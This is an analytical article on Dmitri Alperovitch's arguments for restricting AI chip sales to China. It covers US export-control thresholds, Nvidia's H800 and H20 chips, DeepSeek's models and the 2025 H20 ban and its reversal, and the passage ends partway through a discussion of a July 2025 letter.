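# Dmitri Alperovitch on DeepSeek and the sale of Nvidia's H20 chips to China

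## Who Alperovitch is, and how the chip rules worked before DeepSeek

Dmitri Alperovitch is an American cybersecurity entrepreneur and writer on geopolitics who co-founded the security company CrowdStrike and now chairs Silverado Policy Accelerator, a non-profit think tank. He argues that the United States should sell China no advanced AI chips. Companies use these chips to build and run AI models, and Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them. The US government has restricted their sale to China since October 2022. The debate over how strict the limits should be intensified in 2025. In January, the Chinese company DeepSeek startled American policymakers with a strong new model. The government banned sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April, allowed them again in July, and decided in December to permit sales of the more powerful H200.

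### From hacking investigations to a second cold war

Alperovitch spent his childhood in the Soviet Union and left Russia in 1994, aged 13. His concern with China began in January 2010, when Google asked the security firm he worked for to help investigate a break-in, as he recalled in *Confronting the China Challenge, With Dmitri Alperovitch*, an April 2025 podcast interview from the Council on Foreign Relations. He concluded that the Chinese government had hacked Google and dozens of other companies, taking trade secrets and reading the Gmail accounts of Tibetan activists. He named the case Operation Aurora. More investigations followed, including Night Dragon and Shady Rat, and by 2011 he was calling Chinese hacking the greatest transfer of wealth in history.

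An exchange at the White House that year explains a good deal about his later views. Alperovitch was briefing national security staff when an official told him not to worry, because the Chinese couldn't innovate as long as they kept stealing. He thought this was condescending and historically wrong. Soviet spies stole the design of the atomic bomb from the Manhattan Project, but Soviet physicists then built a hydrogen bomb of their own design. He concluded that a country can steal first and innovate later, and that China was doing so.

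Aurora led him to start CrowdStrike, where he was chief technology officer until 2020. He told the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk that he left to set up Silverado and work on China full time. The interview, *Cold War II Grand Strategy*, was about his 2024 book *World on the Brink*, whose central claim is that the United States and China are already in a second cold war. Alperovitch lists the parallels with the first: a worldwide contest for influence, an arms race, a space race, a spy war, economic warfare, and a flashpoint, Taiwan, which he likens to West Berlin around 1961. He wants containment, possibly for many decades, and doesn't call for regime change in Beijing. Above all, he wants to deter an invasion of Taiwan, and he thinks the most dangerous years will be 2028 to 2032.

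The usual objection to the comparison is that the American and Chinese economies depend on each other in a way the American and Soviet economies never did. Alperovitch told ChinaTalk that the West lent heavily to the Soviet bloc and sold it the technology that ran its oil and gas industry, and that the ties with China are loosening anyway. He concedes that the scale is different, which is a large concession, since he puts US trade with China at about $600 billion a year. It doesn't undercut his point that countries can trade and remain rivals.

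On this premise, selling chips to China is primarily a security decision, not a commercial one. Alperovitch counts AI, biotechnology, space and green energy as the four technologies whose leader will dominate the century, and AI runs on advanced chips. If war over Taiwan is possible within a few years, selling China those chips means equipping the other side. He often cites the first cold war, arguing that nobody proposed selling supercomputers to Moscow on the grounds that some would get through anyway. As a boy he played on a Soviet copy of the IBM PC at his father's workplace. Such copies were scarce and worse than the original, and he told the Council on Foreign Relations that he wants China to be in the same position.

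Alperovitch favors "unidirectional entanglement", which means making China more dependent on the United States and the United States less dependent on China, so that Washington has something it can threaten to withdraw. He does not want to end all trade, and would keep importing Chinese toys, for example. In 2024 he was willing to sell China "almost any chip except the really advanced GPUs" (graphics processing units, the usual kind of AI chip). He would also have let Chinese customers use American AI models if they kept the models away from the military and from surveillance of the population, but he would have given Chinese chip factories no help.

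If dependence gives leverage, that is also an argument for selling chips, because a China that runs its AI on Nvidia chips is more dependent than one that has to make its own. People who favour sales make this argument. Alperovitch tries to resolve the tension by selling access to the models but not the hardware. The distinction is reasonable, because an American company can end access to a model the same day, while a delivered chip keeps working whatever Washington later decides. But it only helps if Chinese customers would accept a service on those terms.

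### What an AI chip has to do

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. Training produces the model by running huge amounts of text or other data through chips, which repeatedly adjust the parameters to improve the model's predictions. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Training and inference rely most heavily on different parts of the hardware, and that difference is central to most of the history of the export rules.

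During inference, a language model writes its answer in pieces of roughly a word each, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory again for each piece. If the parameters fill 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 1,000 gigabytes a second, the chip can read them all ten times a second, so a single user receives about ten words a second at most, even if the processor could do the arithmetic faster. This reading speed is called memory bandwidth. Operators ease the limit by serving many users with each read of the parameters, but a chip with faster memory still has a clear advantage. This is why AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory placed beside the processor.

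Training is different because the text already exists, so a chip can process thousands of words each time it reads the parameters. The bottleneck therefore tends to be processing power, the number of operations a chip performs per second. A large training run also needs thousands of chips at once. Each chip calculates adjustments to the parameters from its own share of the data, and the chips must combine these adjustments before the next step. They do this over the interconnect, the links between chips. If the links are slow, expensive processors sit idle.

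### The 2022 thresholds and the H800

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, issued the first broad restrictions on chip exports to China on 7 October 2022. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) justified them on the grounds that China was using advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions and monitor its citizens.

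A chip needed a licence for China if it crossed two thresholds together. One concerned the interconnect, where the limit was 600 gigabytes a second. The other concerned processing power, for which BIS used a simple score:

score = trillions of operations per second × number of bits in each operation

The limit was 4,800, which is the score of a chip that performs 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers (300 × 16) or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers (600 × 8). BIS would presume against granting a licence for chips above both limits.

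Because the rules covered only chips that exceeded both thresholds, a manufacturer could comply by staying below either one. The interconnect threshold excluded traffic between the processor and its memory, so neither threshold limited memory bandwidth.

Nvidia made chips for China with interconnect speeds below the limit. Its H100, the leading chip of the new generation, was over both limits and has never been legal to sell there. Officials had not expected a quick substitute, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. They assumed that Chinese buyers would have to fall back on a chip from 2017, and that Nvidia would need years to design a new one for the Chinese market. They did not know that Nvidia could alter chips after manufacture. Its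 processors contain tiny electrical fuses that let the company switch off defective parts, and Nvidia blew some of them to slow the interconnect of its older A100 without reducing its processing power. The H800, the Chinese version of the H100 that Nvidia announced in March 2023, took some redesign as well.

Chinese buyers seem to have lost little by using the reduced chips instead of the originals. BIS came to believe that such chips could "provide nearly comparable AI model training capability", a phrase quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSIS points out that there was almost no demand for large-scale smuggling of the originals while the reduced chips were on legal sale. Former officials told CSIS that the government understood the problem by December 2022, but it took another ten months to act. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in the year to October 2023 exceeded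 $9 billion, including some chips of little use for AI.

Alperovitch tells this story with some scorn. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Nvidia went "one inch below" the limit and that Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, bought "a ton" of the resulting chips. He is right on the facts, but it is less clear who is to blame, since Nvidia obeyed the rule as written and the government left it in place for a year.

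### The 2023 revision and the H20

On 17 October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the interconnect test, so that processing power alone could bring a chip under control, according to its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023). To prevent further workarounds, BIS added a limit on performance density, meaning processing power relative to the area of the chip. It also extended the licence requirement to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, which might otherwise have bought the chips abroad. The rule was due to take effect in mid-November, but according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours tighter controls, the government told Nvidia on 23 October to stop exporting the H800 immediately.

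BIS kept the old ceiling of 4,800 and created a lower tier beneath it. Export Compliance Daily, a trade publication, reported that this tier covered chips scoring at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, and chips scoring at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. For some chips in the range, a seller could notify BIS and wait up to 25 days to learn whether it needed a licence.

Nvidia responded with the H20. According to the Institute for Progress, it performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of 148 × 16 = 2,368. This is 32 points below the lower tier's main threshold and just under half the old ceiling. The rules no longer limited interconnect speed, and Nvidia raised it back to 900 gigabytes a second. They had never limited memory bandwidth, which Nvidia kept high.

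So the H20 is a poor chip for training but a good one for inference. The Institute for Progress says it is about 20% better than the banned H100 at inference. That figure comes from the consultancy SemiAnalysis, which published it in November 2023, when the chip was barely public, so it is better read as an estimate than as a measurement of the chip in use. It is still plausible that the H20 is better at inference, because inference depends on memory.

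BIS wrote the 2023 thresholds to catch chips that were, in its words, "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", and by that standard allowing the H20 was reasonable rather than simply careless. Inference has since become more important, because newer models reason at length before they answer and developers also use inference to generate training data. The thresholds were designed around training, so they did little to restrict a chip built for inference.

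The table sets the four Nvidia chips in this dispute against the rules. "Score" is BIS's measure of processing power.

| Chip | Score | Interconnect | Compared with the H100 | Status in China, October 2022 rule | Status in China, October 2023 rule | Status in China during 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | over 4,800 | over 600 GB/s | – | barred | barred | barred |
| H800 | over 4,800 | under 600 GB/s | slower interconnect | legal, sold from 2023 | barred | barred |
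| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | far less processing power, high memory bandwidth | not yet on the market | legal | banned in April, allowed again in July |
| H200 | over 4,800 | over 600 GB/s | more memory | not yet on the market | barred | barred until the December decision to allow sales |

### Memory, and the rest of the world

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began restricting high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but only when it was sold by itself. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) explains that faster processors need faster memory to make use of their speed, and that Chinese AI chips relied on imported HBM. BIS therefore required a licence for any HBM delivering more than 2 gigabytes a second per square millimetre, which every stack then in production exceeded. BIS was targeting Chinese chipmaking,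 above all Huawei's Ascend line, the main domestic alternative to Nvidia.

The same rule exempted HBM already packaged with a processor, so those chips still fell under the existing limits on processing power. A Chinese company could no longer freely import the memory for a chip of its own, but it could still buy an H20 with the memory attached. A leak of the plan almost six months earlier also weakened the rule, because Huawei used the time to stockpile about a year's supply, according to the Institute for Progress. The institute later proposed using memory bandwidth as a criterion for restricting whole chips, which would have covered the H20.

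The Biden administration's last move, the AI diffusion rule of 13 January 2025, dealt with countries other than China. It created a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, as the law firm Kelley Drye described in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025), and put new controls on the parameters of the most advanced closed models. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* summarises the three groups of countries: adversaries such as China and Russia, which could not buy anything the rule covered; 18 allies, which were exempt; and about 120 others, which faced caps.

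Alperovitch welcomed the rule because he saw the middle group of countries as the route by which banned chips reached China. In the interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, he called it a "remarkable order" (and an executive order, though it was a Commerce Department regulation). He said Malaysia and Singapore had become huge importers of Nvidia chips without building the data centres to match. But Singapore's trade figures don't show where the chips ended up. CSIS found that Singapore was the billing address for 18% of Nvidia's revenue in the company's latest financial year but the shipping destination for only 2%, so most of the chips billed there went somewhere else. Industry sources gave CSIS better evidence of smuggling, saying that large operations were moving H100s into China by early 2024.

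Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the diffusion rule, but they never had to. The Trump administration's BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to enforce it, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

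## DeepSeek's models of January 2025 and what he said they showed

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou run by Liang Wenfeng, who also founded High-Flyer, the hedge fund that paid for its early work. In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a language model roughly on the level of OpenAI's GPT-4. On 20 January 2025, the day of Donald Trump's inauguration, it released R1, which reasons at length before it answers. Anyone could download and run either model. DeepSeek also ran R1 as a service at about 4% of the cost of o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, according to *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a RAND commentary by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim.

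V3's training cost of about $5.6 million drew wide attention. DeepSeek trained the model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, according to Tom's Hardware. In its technical report, DeepSeek calculated the cost by multiplying about 2.8 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The 2,048 chips would supply that many hours in 57 days.

The $5.6 million is an estimate of what it would cost to rent the chips for the final training run. In a January 2025 essay, Heim and Sihao Huang point out that it leaves out salaries, earlier experiments, data and the cost of setting up the infrastructure. DeepSeek also had far more hardware than the run required. It had assembled 10,000 of Nvidia's older A100s before the controls, and Heim and Huang mention reports of 50,000 H800s. The H800 figure is somewhat doubtful. The analyst Dylan Patel had guessed that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips from the whole H100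 generation, which includes the H800 and the H20, and by late January a guest on American television was talking about 50,000 top chips obtained illegally.

Investors still took fright, and the Nasdaq fell by more than 3% on 27 January. A Reuters profile carried by Fidelity, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, attributed a global sell-off in technology shares to DeepSeek's free assistant. Investors worried that if 2,000 second-best chips were enough, American companies might not need the hundreds of thousands they were buying. Dozens of Chinese researchers and investors had reached a different conclusion at a closed-door meeting on 26 January. ChinaTalk, which translated their discussion, gives as a core conclusion that "demand for compute remains strong and no company has enough".

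### The argument of 28 January

Alperovitch's response appeared the day after the sell-off in a podcast interview, Elevated Thoughts' *World on the Brink* (2025). His premise was that nobody can build AI without chips. DeepSeek had reported using H800s, which he considered practically identical to the banned H100. Nvidia had sold China a great many H800s before the US government banned them too in October 2023. He therefore thought DeepSeek's success showed what a good Chinese team could do with nearly the best American hardware, but little about what it could do without that hardware. He said many people he had talked to suspected that DeepSeek had also used smuggled H100s, but he didn't rest his argument on that suspicion.

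Reporters had been asking Alperovitch whether DeepSeek proved that export controls don't work. He answered that the United States had never been serious about them. Unless it cut off everything, he said, "you might as well just not even try". That included chipmaking machines, which come almost entirely from companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. The Biden administration had described its policy as a small yard with a high fence, meaning strict controls on a few technologies. Alperovitch thought this was the worst option because it angered China without slowing it down much. He allowed that someone could make a legitimate case for dropping the controls to avoid a conflict, though he rejects it.

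His claim about the H800 is well supported. Heim and Huang agree that it performed about as well as the H100 for DeepSeek's purposes. They add that real restrictions began only in October 2023, so it was too early to call them a failure. In the RAND commentary, Lin and Heim write that an effective rule would have forced DeepSeek to train V3 on H20s, which have 6.7 times less processing power than the H100. They calculate that DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 chips instead of 2,048 to do the same arithmetic in the same time.

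That calculation also counts against his all-or-nothing rule. The H20 was legal to sell, yet restricting China to it would have made training several times harder. Lin and Heim therefore treat controls as constraints that add up over time, a more modest and better-supported position than his. His answer also carries a risk, because if every Chinese success shows only that the rules were too loose, no success could ever count against the rules. DeepSeek V3 avoids this problem because the gap in the rules that allowed H800 sales is documented, but a model trained on chips bought after October 2023 would need its own evidence of a gap.

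His charge of hypocrisy against industry is weaker. He said companies had been "up in arms" about the AI diffusion rule in mid-January and were screaming about Chinese progress two weeks later, but he named no company that had done both. He also described the rule as aimed primarily at China. Its new limits fell mostly on other countries, so a company could object to them and worry about DeepSeek without contradicting itself.

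### Did scarcity make DeepSeek better?

John Villasenor drew the opposite lesson a day later, in Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025). He argued that American companies could always add more chips, so they felt little pressure to use them efficiently. Chinese engineers, who couldn't add more, found ways to train strong models with fewer. The controls may therefore be speeding up China's progress. Once China can make its own advanced chips, it will have both the chips and the efficient methods. He would rather see the United States stay ahead by investing at home.

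This depends on scarcity having caused the efficiency, and the evidence for that is mixed. In a July 2024 interview with a Chinese outlet, available in English as ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, Liang said that DeepSeek studied new model designs to get more capability out of limited resources, which fits Villasenor's account. But when asked about the company's best-known invention, a design that cuts a model's memory use to between 5% and 13% of the usual amount, he didn't mention chip controls. He said it began with a young researcher who had looked at how such designs were evolving and thought of an alternative, which a team then spent months getting to work. Heim and Huang suspect that DeepSeek's large stock of chips mattered more than scarcity, because it let the company work out its methods by trial and error.

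Models were already getting cheaper to train. Lin and Heim estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months over 12 years, a total reduction by a factor of about 262,000. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, 21 months before V3. At this rate, a model of the same quality should have needed about a sixth of the computing power by the time V3 came out. Lin and Heim also ask why the companies with the most chips are in the lead if a shortage of chips produces better ideas.

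Their other reply is that greater efficiency also helps companies with more chips. Suppose a new method halves the computing power needed for a given result. A company with 2,000 chips can now do what used to take 4,000, and a company with 200,000 can do what used to take 400,000. The small company can do things it couldn't before, but the large one can still do a hundred times as much. DeepSeek published its methods in detail, so American companies were free to copy them.

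This seems right if the question is who leads and if more computing power keeps producing better models. It is less useful to someone worried about China reaching a particular dangerous capability at all, because more efficient methods let developers achieve each capability with smaller clusters. Heim and Huang accept that AI capabilities will spread regardless of controls. They claim that controls gain time and are most effective at limiting uses that need a great deal of computing power, such as mass surveillance. Alperovitch talks about a race that one side wins, so the reply supports his argument better than it would support a policy of keeping AI from China altogether.

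### What he has said about DeepSeek since

Alperovitch's later statements about DeepSeek are less reliable. In December 2025 he said on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD* that DeepSeek "was built on H100 chips, which, until recently, were not restricted". In January he had said that DeepSeek admitted to using H800s, and had mentioned H100s only as a suspicion. The H100 had never been legal to sell to China. If he meant the H800, it had been banned for more than two years. He probably misspoke, and the correct version would have supported his argument just as well, but anyone who heard only this version would think there had been no export controls to get around.

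The error in his testimony to Congress matters more, because it was in writing and he built an argument on it. In *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch* (2026), which he submitted to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party in April, he argued that the race with China "all comes down to compute" and that talent, data and money were not the binding constraint. As evidence, he quoted Liang on the chip embargo and wrote that DeepSeek needs "twice the computing power to achieve the same results" because it can't get the best technology.

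Liang gave a different cause when an interviewer asked him in July 2024 where the gap between China and the international frontier came from. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said that the best Chinese work might be behind by a factor of two in model structure and training dynamics, meaning how people design and train the models, and so needed twice the computing power. He added another factor of two for data efficiency, making four times the computing power in all. He was comparing China's best work with the world's best, before V3 and R1 existed, and he said that DeepSeek was trying to close these gaps.

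Liang's remark about the embargo comes later, in answer to a question about raising money. He says that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", so Alperovitch is right that Liang regarded chips as DeepSeek's main constraint, but wrong to join the two remarks with "because". The mistake may not have started with Alperovitch. His footnote cites a January 2025 RAND commentary by Heim, and in the essay that Heim and Huang published that month, the quotation begins just after Liang names the cause.

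With the cause restored, the quotation does not support the claim that compute is all that matters, because Liang named two shortcomings that more chips would not fix. One of them concerned data, which Alperovitch had just ruled out. Elsewhere in the interview, Liang said that Chinese companies lacked confidence and didn't know how to organise talented people. A limited version of Alperovitch's point still holds. A company whose methods are half as efficient needs twice as many chips, so a chip ban hurts it more.

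### Distillation

A developer can also make up for a shortage of chips by learning from a competitor's strong model. In distillation, the developer sends that model a large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The competitor has already paid for the experiments and computing power behind those answers, and the copier gets some of the benefit for the price of the queries.

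In February 2026 the American AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using more than 24,000 fake accounts to distill its model Claude. Alperovitch wasn't surprised. He told TechCrunch that theft by distillation was "part of the reason for the rapid progress of Chinese AI models", in remarks reproduced in Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of mining Claude* (2026). He saw the news as another reason not to sell these companies any chips.

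This is hard to reconcile with what he told Congress two months later. If distillation explains part of China's progress, then compute doesn't explain all of it, and a complete ban on chips would still leave distillation as a route to progress. He partly acknowledged this in his testimony, where he also asked Congress to have the FBI work with AI companies against networks of fake accounts. The two explanations can both be true, though together they make a more complicated theory than the one he gave the committee. A company that copies needs a leader to copy from, and it still needs chips to train on the answers and serve its customers, so compute may determine who leads while distillation keeps the followers close. Chips and copied answers are also more useful together than separately, which gives some support to his conclusion about sales.

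Distillation is also a problem for his older idea of selling China access to American models instead of hardware, because a company that cuts off a customer can't take back the answers the customer has already collected.

### DeepSeek in late 2026

In the December 2025 interview, Alperovitch predicted a second and worse DeepSeek shock and put the leading Chinese models at most 12 months behind. A US government test supports his estimate. DeepSeek released a preview of its next main model, V4, in April 2026, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), tested the larger version, V4 Pro, on nine benchmarks. It found V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, while the results DeepSeek chose to publish suggested a gap of about two months.

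The gap varied widely between tests. On one set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On an unpublished programming test, which no developer could have prepared for, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI combines the results on a scale where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 12 times as high (3 to the power of 460/200).

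DeepSeek has since improved its models. V4.1 Flash, released in September, has about a third of V4 Pro's parameters, but it overtook an August update of V4 Pro on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, at roughly a quarter of the price, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026). Early outside tests suggested that it performed well for its price but did not clearly lead American models, Franzen (2026) reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*. By November DeepSeek seemed to be trying out a stronger V4.1 Pro on some users. In one developer's private test, it completed 32 of 50 tasks, up from 24 for the August version, according to a report carried by the Chinese portal 凤凰网, *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026).

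It is less clear which chips DeepSeek trains on. According to The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*, Huawei said its Ascend chips did part of the training of V4 Flash, the smaller V4 model, while DeepSeek didn't say whether it had also used Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware reported that V4 avoided Nvidia altogether, which goes further than Huawei's own claim. An unnamed senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained V4 in China on Nvidia's most advanced chips despite the export controls. Reuters couldn't find out how the official knew.

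Some of the best evidence on whether DeepSeek used smuggled chips comes from Liang, if the leaked minutes of his meeting with investors are accurate. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, from August 2026, reports that Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips, fewer than it sold to China's big internet companies. Liang said that those companies needed Huawei's chips more, because DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips". DeepSeek buys from Huawei mainly to support a Chinese hardware industry. If "noncompliant" means smuggled, as it appears to, Alperovitch was right to suspect smuggling, at least by 2026. Liang's remark also suggests that DeepSeek still preferred Nvidia's chips when it could get them.

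Huawei's chips have made more progress in inference than in training. Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training in June. By December DeepSeek was running V4.1 Flash for customers on Ascend chips and had published the code for doing so, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). DeepSeek reportedly plans to use the Ascend 950 as the main hardware for training V5 in 2027, according to Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026). If that works, DeepSeek will be able to develop new models without Nvidia, and Alperovitch's case for controls will depend much more on chipmaking machines.

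## The H20, banned in April 2025 and allowed again in July

DeepSeek's R1 made Nvidia's H20 more valuable. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had allowed the chip because it was weak at training, but a reasoning model like R1 does much of its computation after training, while generating an answer. Somala reports in *Ban the H20*, a guest essay for ChinaTalk, that orders from ByteDance, Tencent and other Chinese companies jumped after DeepSeek's releases. The US government then banned the chip, allowed it again and asked for a share of the revenue. By then, the Chinese government was discouraging companies from buying it.

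### Why a chip that is weak at training matters

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens, or word-sized pieces of text, before it answers, and the chip has to run the whole model for each one. Inference is now also part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model uses inference to attempt many problems, and the training software strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. The Institute for Progress argued in its April 2025 study of the H20 that inference chips had therefore become critical to developing the best models as well as to running them.

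Suppose a chip runs a model of 70 billion parameters for a single user, and each parameter takes up one byte. The chip has to read 70 gigabytes from memory for every token. The H20's memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes a second and the H100's delivers 3,350, so their top speeds are:

H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens a second

H100: 3,350 ÷ 70 ≈ 48 tokens a second

The H20 is 19% faster here, although the H100 has about 6.7 times its processing power (989 trillion 16-bit operations a second against 148 trillion). That 19% is close to the 20% advantage at inference that critics of H20 sales often quote.

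The result changes when a chip serves many users at once, because it can read the parameters once and use them to produce a token for every user. Serving thirty users therefore takes thirty times the arithmetic of serving one, but no more reading. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 140 billion in total. The H20 can do 296 trillion 8-bit operations a second, enough for about 2,100 tokens, and the H100 can do about 1,980 trillion, enough for about 14,100. The table gives the most that each chip could produce if nothing else slowed it down.

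| Users at once | H20, total tokens a second | H100, total tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 | 48 |
| 30 | 1,710 | 1,440 |
| 100 | 2,110 | 4,790 |
| 300 | 2,110 | 14,100 |

The H100 overtakes at about 44 users, and with a few hundred it produces nearly seven times as much.

Long conversations, however, favor the H20. A chip stores intermediate results for the whole conversation so far and rereads them for each new token. Once the model is loaded, the H20 has 26 of its 96 gigabytes left for these results, and the H100 has 10 of its 80. If each conversation needs 2 gigabytes, the H20 can handle 13 at once and the H100 only five, far too few to make use of its faster processor. Operators usually spread a large model over several chips, which leaves more memory free on each chip and reduces the H20's advantage.

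Processing power limits how fast a chip can read a user's question, because the chip can process all the question's tokens together. At full speed, the H20 would take nearly five seconds to read a 10,000-token document, and the H100 about 0.7 seconds. Somala notes that DeepSeek's memory-saving design makes processing power the main limit for short and medium conversations, which also helps the H100.

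The H20 performs better than the H100 at some kinds of inference and much worse at others. China can't legally buy the H100, so the more useful comparison is with Chinese chips. The Institute for Progress put Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 910C, at about 60% of the H100's inference performance. The technology analyst Jimmy Goodrich told The Decoder that the H20's memory bandwidth was "beyond any current domestic Chinese chip".

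### From the April ban to the 15% deal

By early April 2025, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than $16 billion worth of H20s. The Institute for Progress estimated that the orders covered 1.3 million chips, at about $12,000 each, and that China already had roughly a million.

The institute argued that these sales were probably illegal already. A separate rule forbids the export of chips, including some below the main thresholds, for use in a Chinese supercomputer. To comply, the buyers would have had to divide their chips among about 500 data centres with fewer than 2,700 H20s in each. That would make little sense, since AI companies gain a great deal from using their chips together. The institute also suspected that Tencent had already broken the rule when it trained a model called Hunyuan-Large. The evidence for this was weaker because Tencent hadn't disclosed how long the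 training took, and a cluster small enough to comply could have done it in four months or more.

The institute published its study on 15 April, the same day Nvidia disclosed that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The US government required the licence because it feared that the chips would end up in supercomputers. It had told Nvidia about the requirement six days earlier, so the study didn't prompt the ban. Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia expected a charge of $5.5 billion. The actual charge was $4.5 billion, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO takes a shot at U.S. policy*, which described the ban as part of Trump's trade war with China.

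The ban lasted three months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump at the White House on 10 July, and Nvidia announced the reversal four days later, according to the research firm Rhodium Group. S&P Global reported that, according to Nvidia, the government had assured the company it would get the licences. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the decision was part of an agreement reached in trade talks with Beijing, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US to Lift Export Curbs on Nvidia's H20 Chips to China* (2025).

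Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to a deal for Chinese rare earths, the metals used in powerful magnets. He also called the H20 Nvidia's "fourth best" chip and said selling it wasn't material, according to Axios' *What investors see in the sale of AI chips to China* (2025). If the chip mattered so little, it is not obvious why China would give up anything valuable to get it. Axios reported in August that the details of the rare-earths deal had not fully materialised, and International Intrigue's *Trump demands 15% of Nvidia’s China revenue* reported that China disputed there had been such a swap.

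On 11 August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from these chip sales to China, as the Associated Press reported in Fortune's *We negotiated a little deal* (2025). Nvidia would have paid $2.4 billion on the $16 billion of orders from the spring. An anonymous critic quoted in the Financial Times asked whether the next step was "letting Lockheed Martin sell F-35s to China for a 15% commission". The Congressional Research Service noted that the deal might conflict with the Constitution, which prohibits federal taxes on exports, and with a statute that prohibits BIS from charging fees for export licences.

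The payment to the government did not reduce any danger the H20 posed in Chinese hands, so whatever risk existed in April remained in August.

### What Alperovitch said about the H20

Alperovitch has said little publicly about the H20. In his Elevated Thoughts interview of January 2025, he described Nvidia's workarounds up to the H800, after which, he said, the government lowered the permitted standard "significantly further". He never named the H20, which Nvidia then designed to fit just under the new limit, though it would have been a good example for his argument.

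He also didn't name the H20 in his interview with the Council on Foreign Relations, recorded on 2 April, a week before the government told Nvidia about the ban. He said there that China should remain "dependent on us on critical technologies like AI and semiconductors", so that Washington could threaten to cut it off if it invaded Taiwan. In the same interview he wanted Chinese computing to be as scarce and second-rate as the Soviet kind. More than a million H20s would hardly have achieved that, so he probably didn't mean the remark about dependence as an argument for selling them.

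On 16 July, two days after Nvidia announced the reversal, Alperovitch posted a proposal on X for verifying where exported chips are. The proposal's title refers to enforcement and a bill called the Chip Security Act, but not to the H20. He cites the proposal in his April 2026 testimony to Congress, which doesn't mention the H20. In his December 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, only the host brought up the chip. He may have commented on the ban or the reversal in other posts or to reporters.

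His later principles clearly support a ban. In his testimony, Alperovitch opposed all licences for advanced AI chips and said that nobody in 1962 would have sold Moscow even America's second-best rocket technology. He also wanted to forbid the sale of any electronics to Tencent, one of the three big H20 buyers, because, he said, the Pentagon had designated it a military end user. That overstates the Pentagon's action, since his footnote cites its list of Chinese military companies, which mainly affects defence contracts and doesn't itself ban exports.

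Alperovitch's view of H20 sales in early 2025 is harder to determine. A year earlier he had been willing to sell China almost any chip except "the really advanced GPUs", and the H20 could be counted either way because its memory was advanced but its processing power was modest.

Alperovitch told ChinaTalk in December, when discussing the H200, that he could understand a chip sale made in exchange for something the United States badly needed, "like rare earths". Lutnick had described the H20 decision as that kind of exchange. Alperovitch didn't say he would have accepted such a deal, and accepting one would have contradicted the absolute rule he gave Congress four months later. But the remark suggests that in December he still thought of chips partly as something to bargain with. The Congressional Research Service objected generally to this kind of bargaining, pointing out that past American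 governments had refused to negotiate with China over export controls.

### The letter of 28 July

Twenty former officials and policy analysts made the fullest case against the reversal in a letter to Lutnick on 28 July, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025). Alperovitch did not sign it, but the signatories included Matt Pottinger, deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term; Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the National Security Agency; and Tim Fist, who co-wrote the Institute for Progress study.

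Their first argument was that the H20 would power China's next generation of leading models. They wrote that it outperforms the H100 at inference, but did not mention that this depends on the number of users and the length of the conversations. Their broader point does not depend on the comparison, because a million good inference chips would add a lot to what Chinese companies had.

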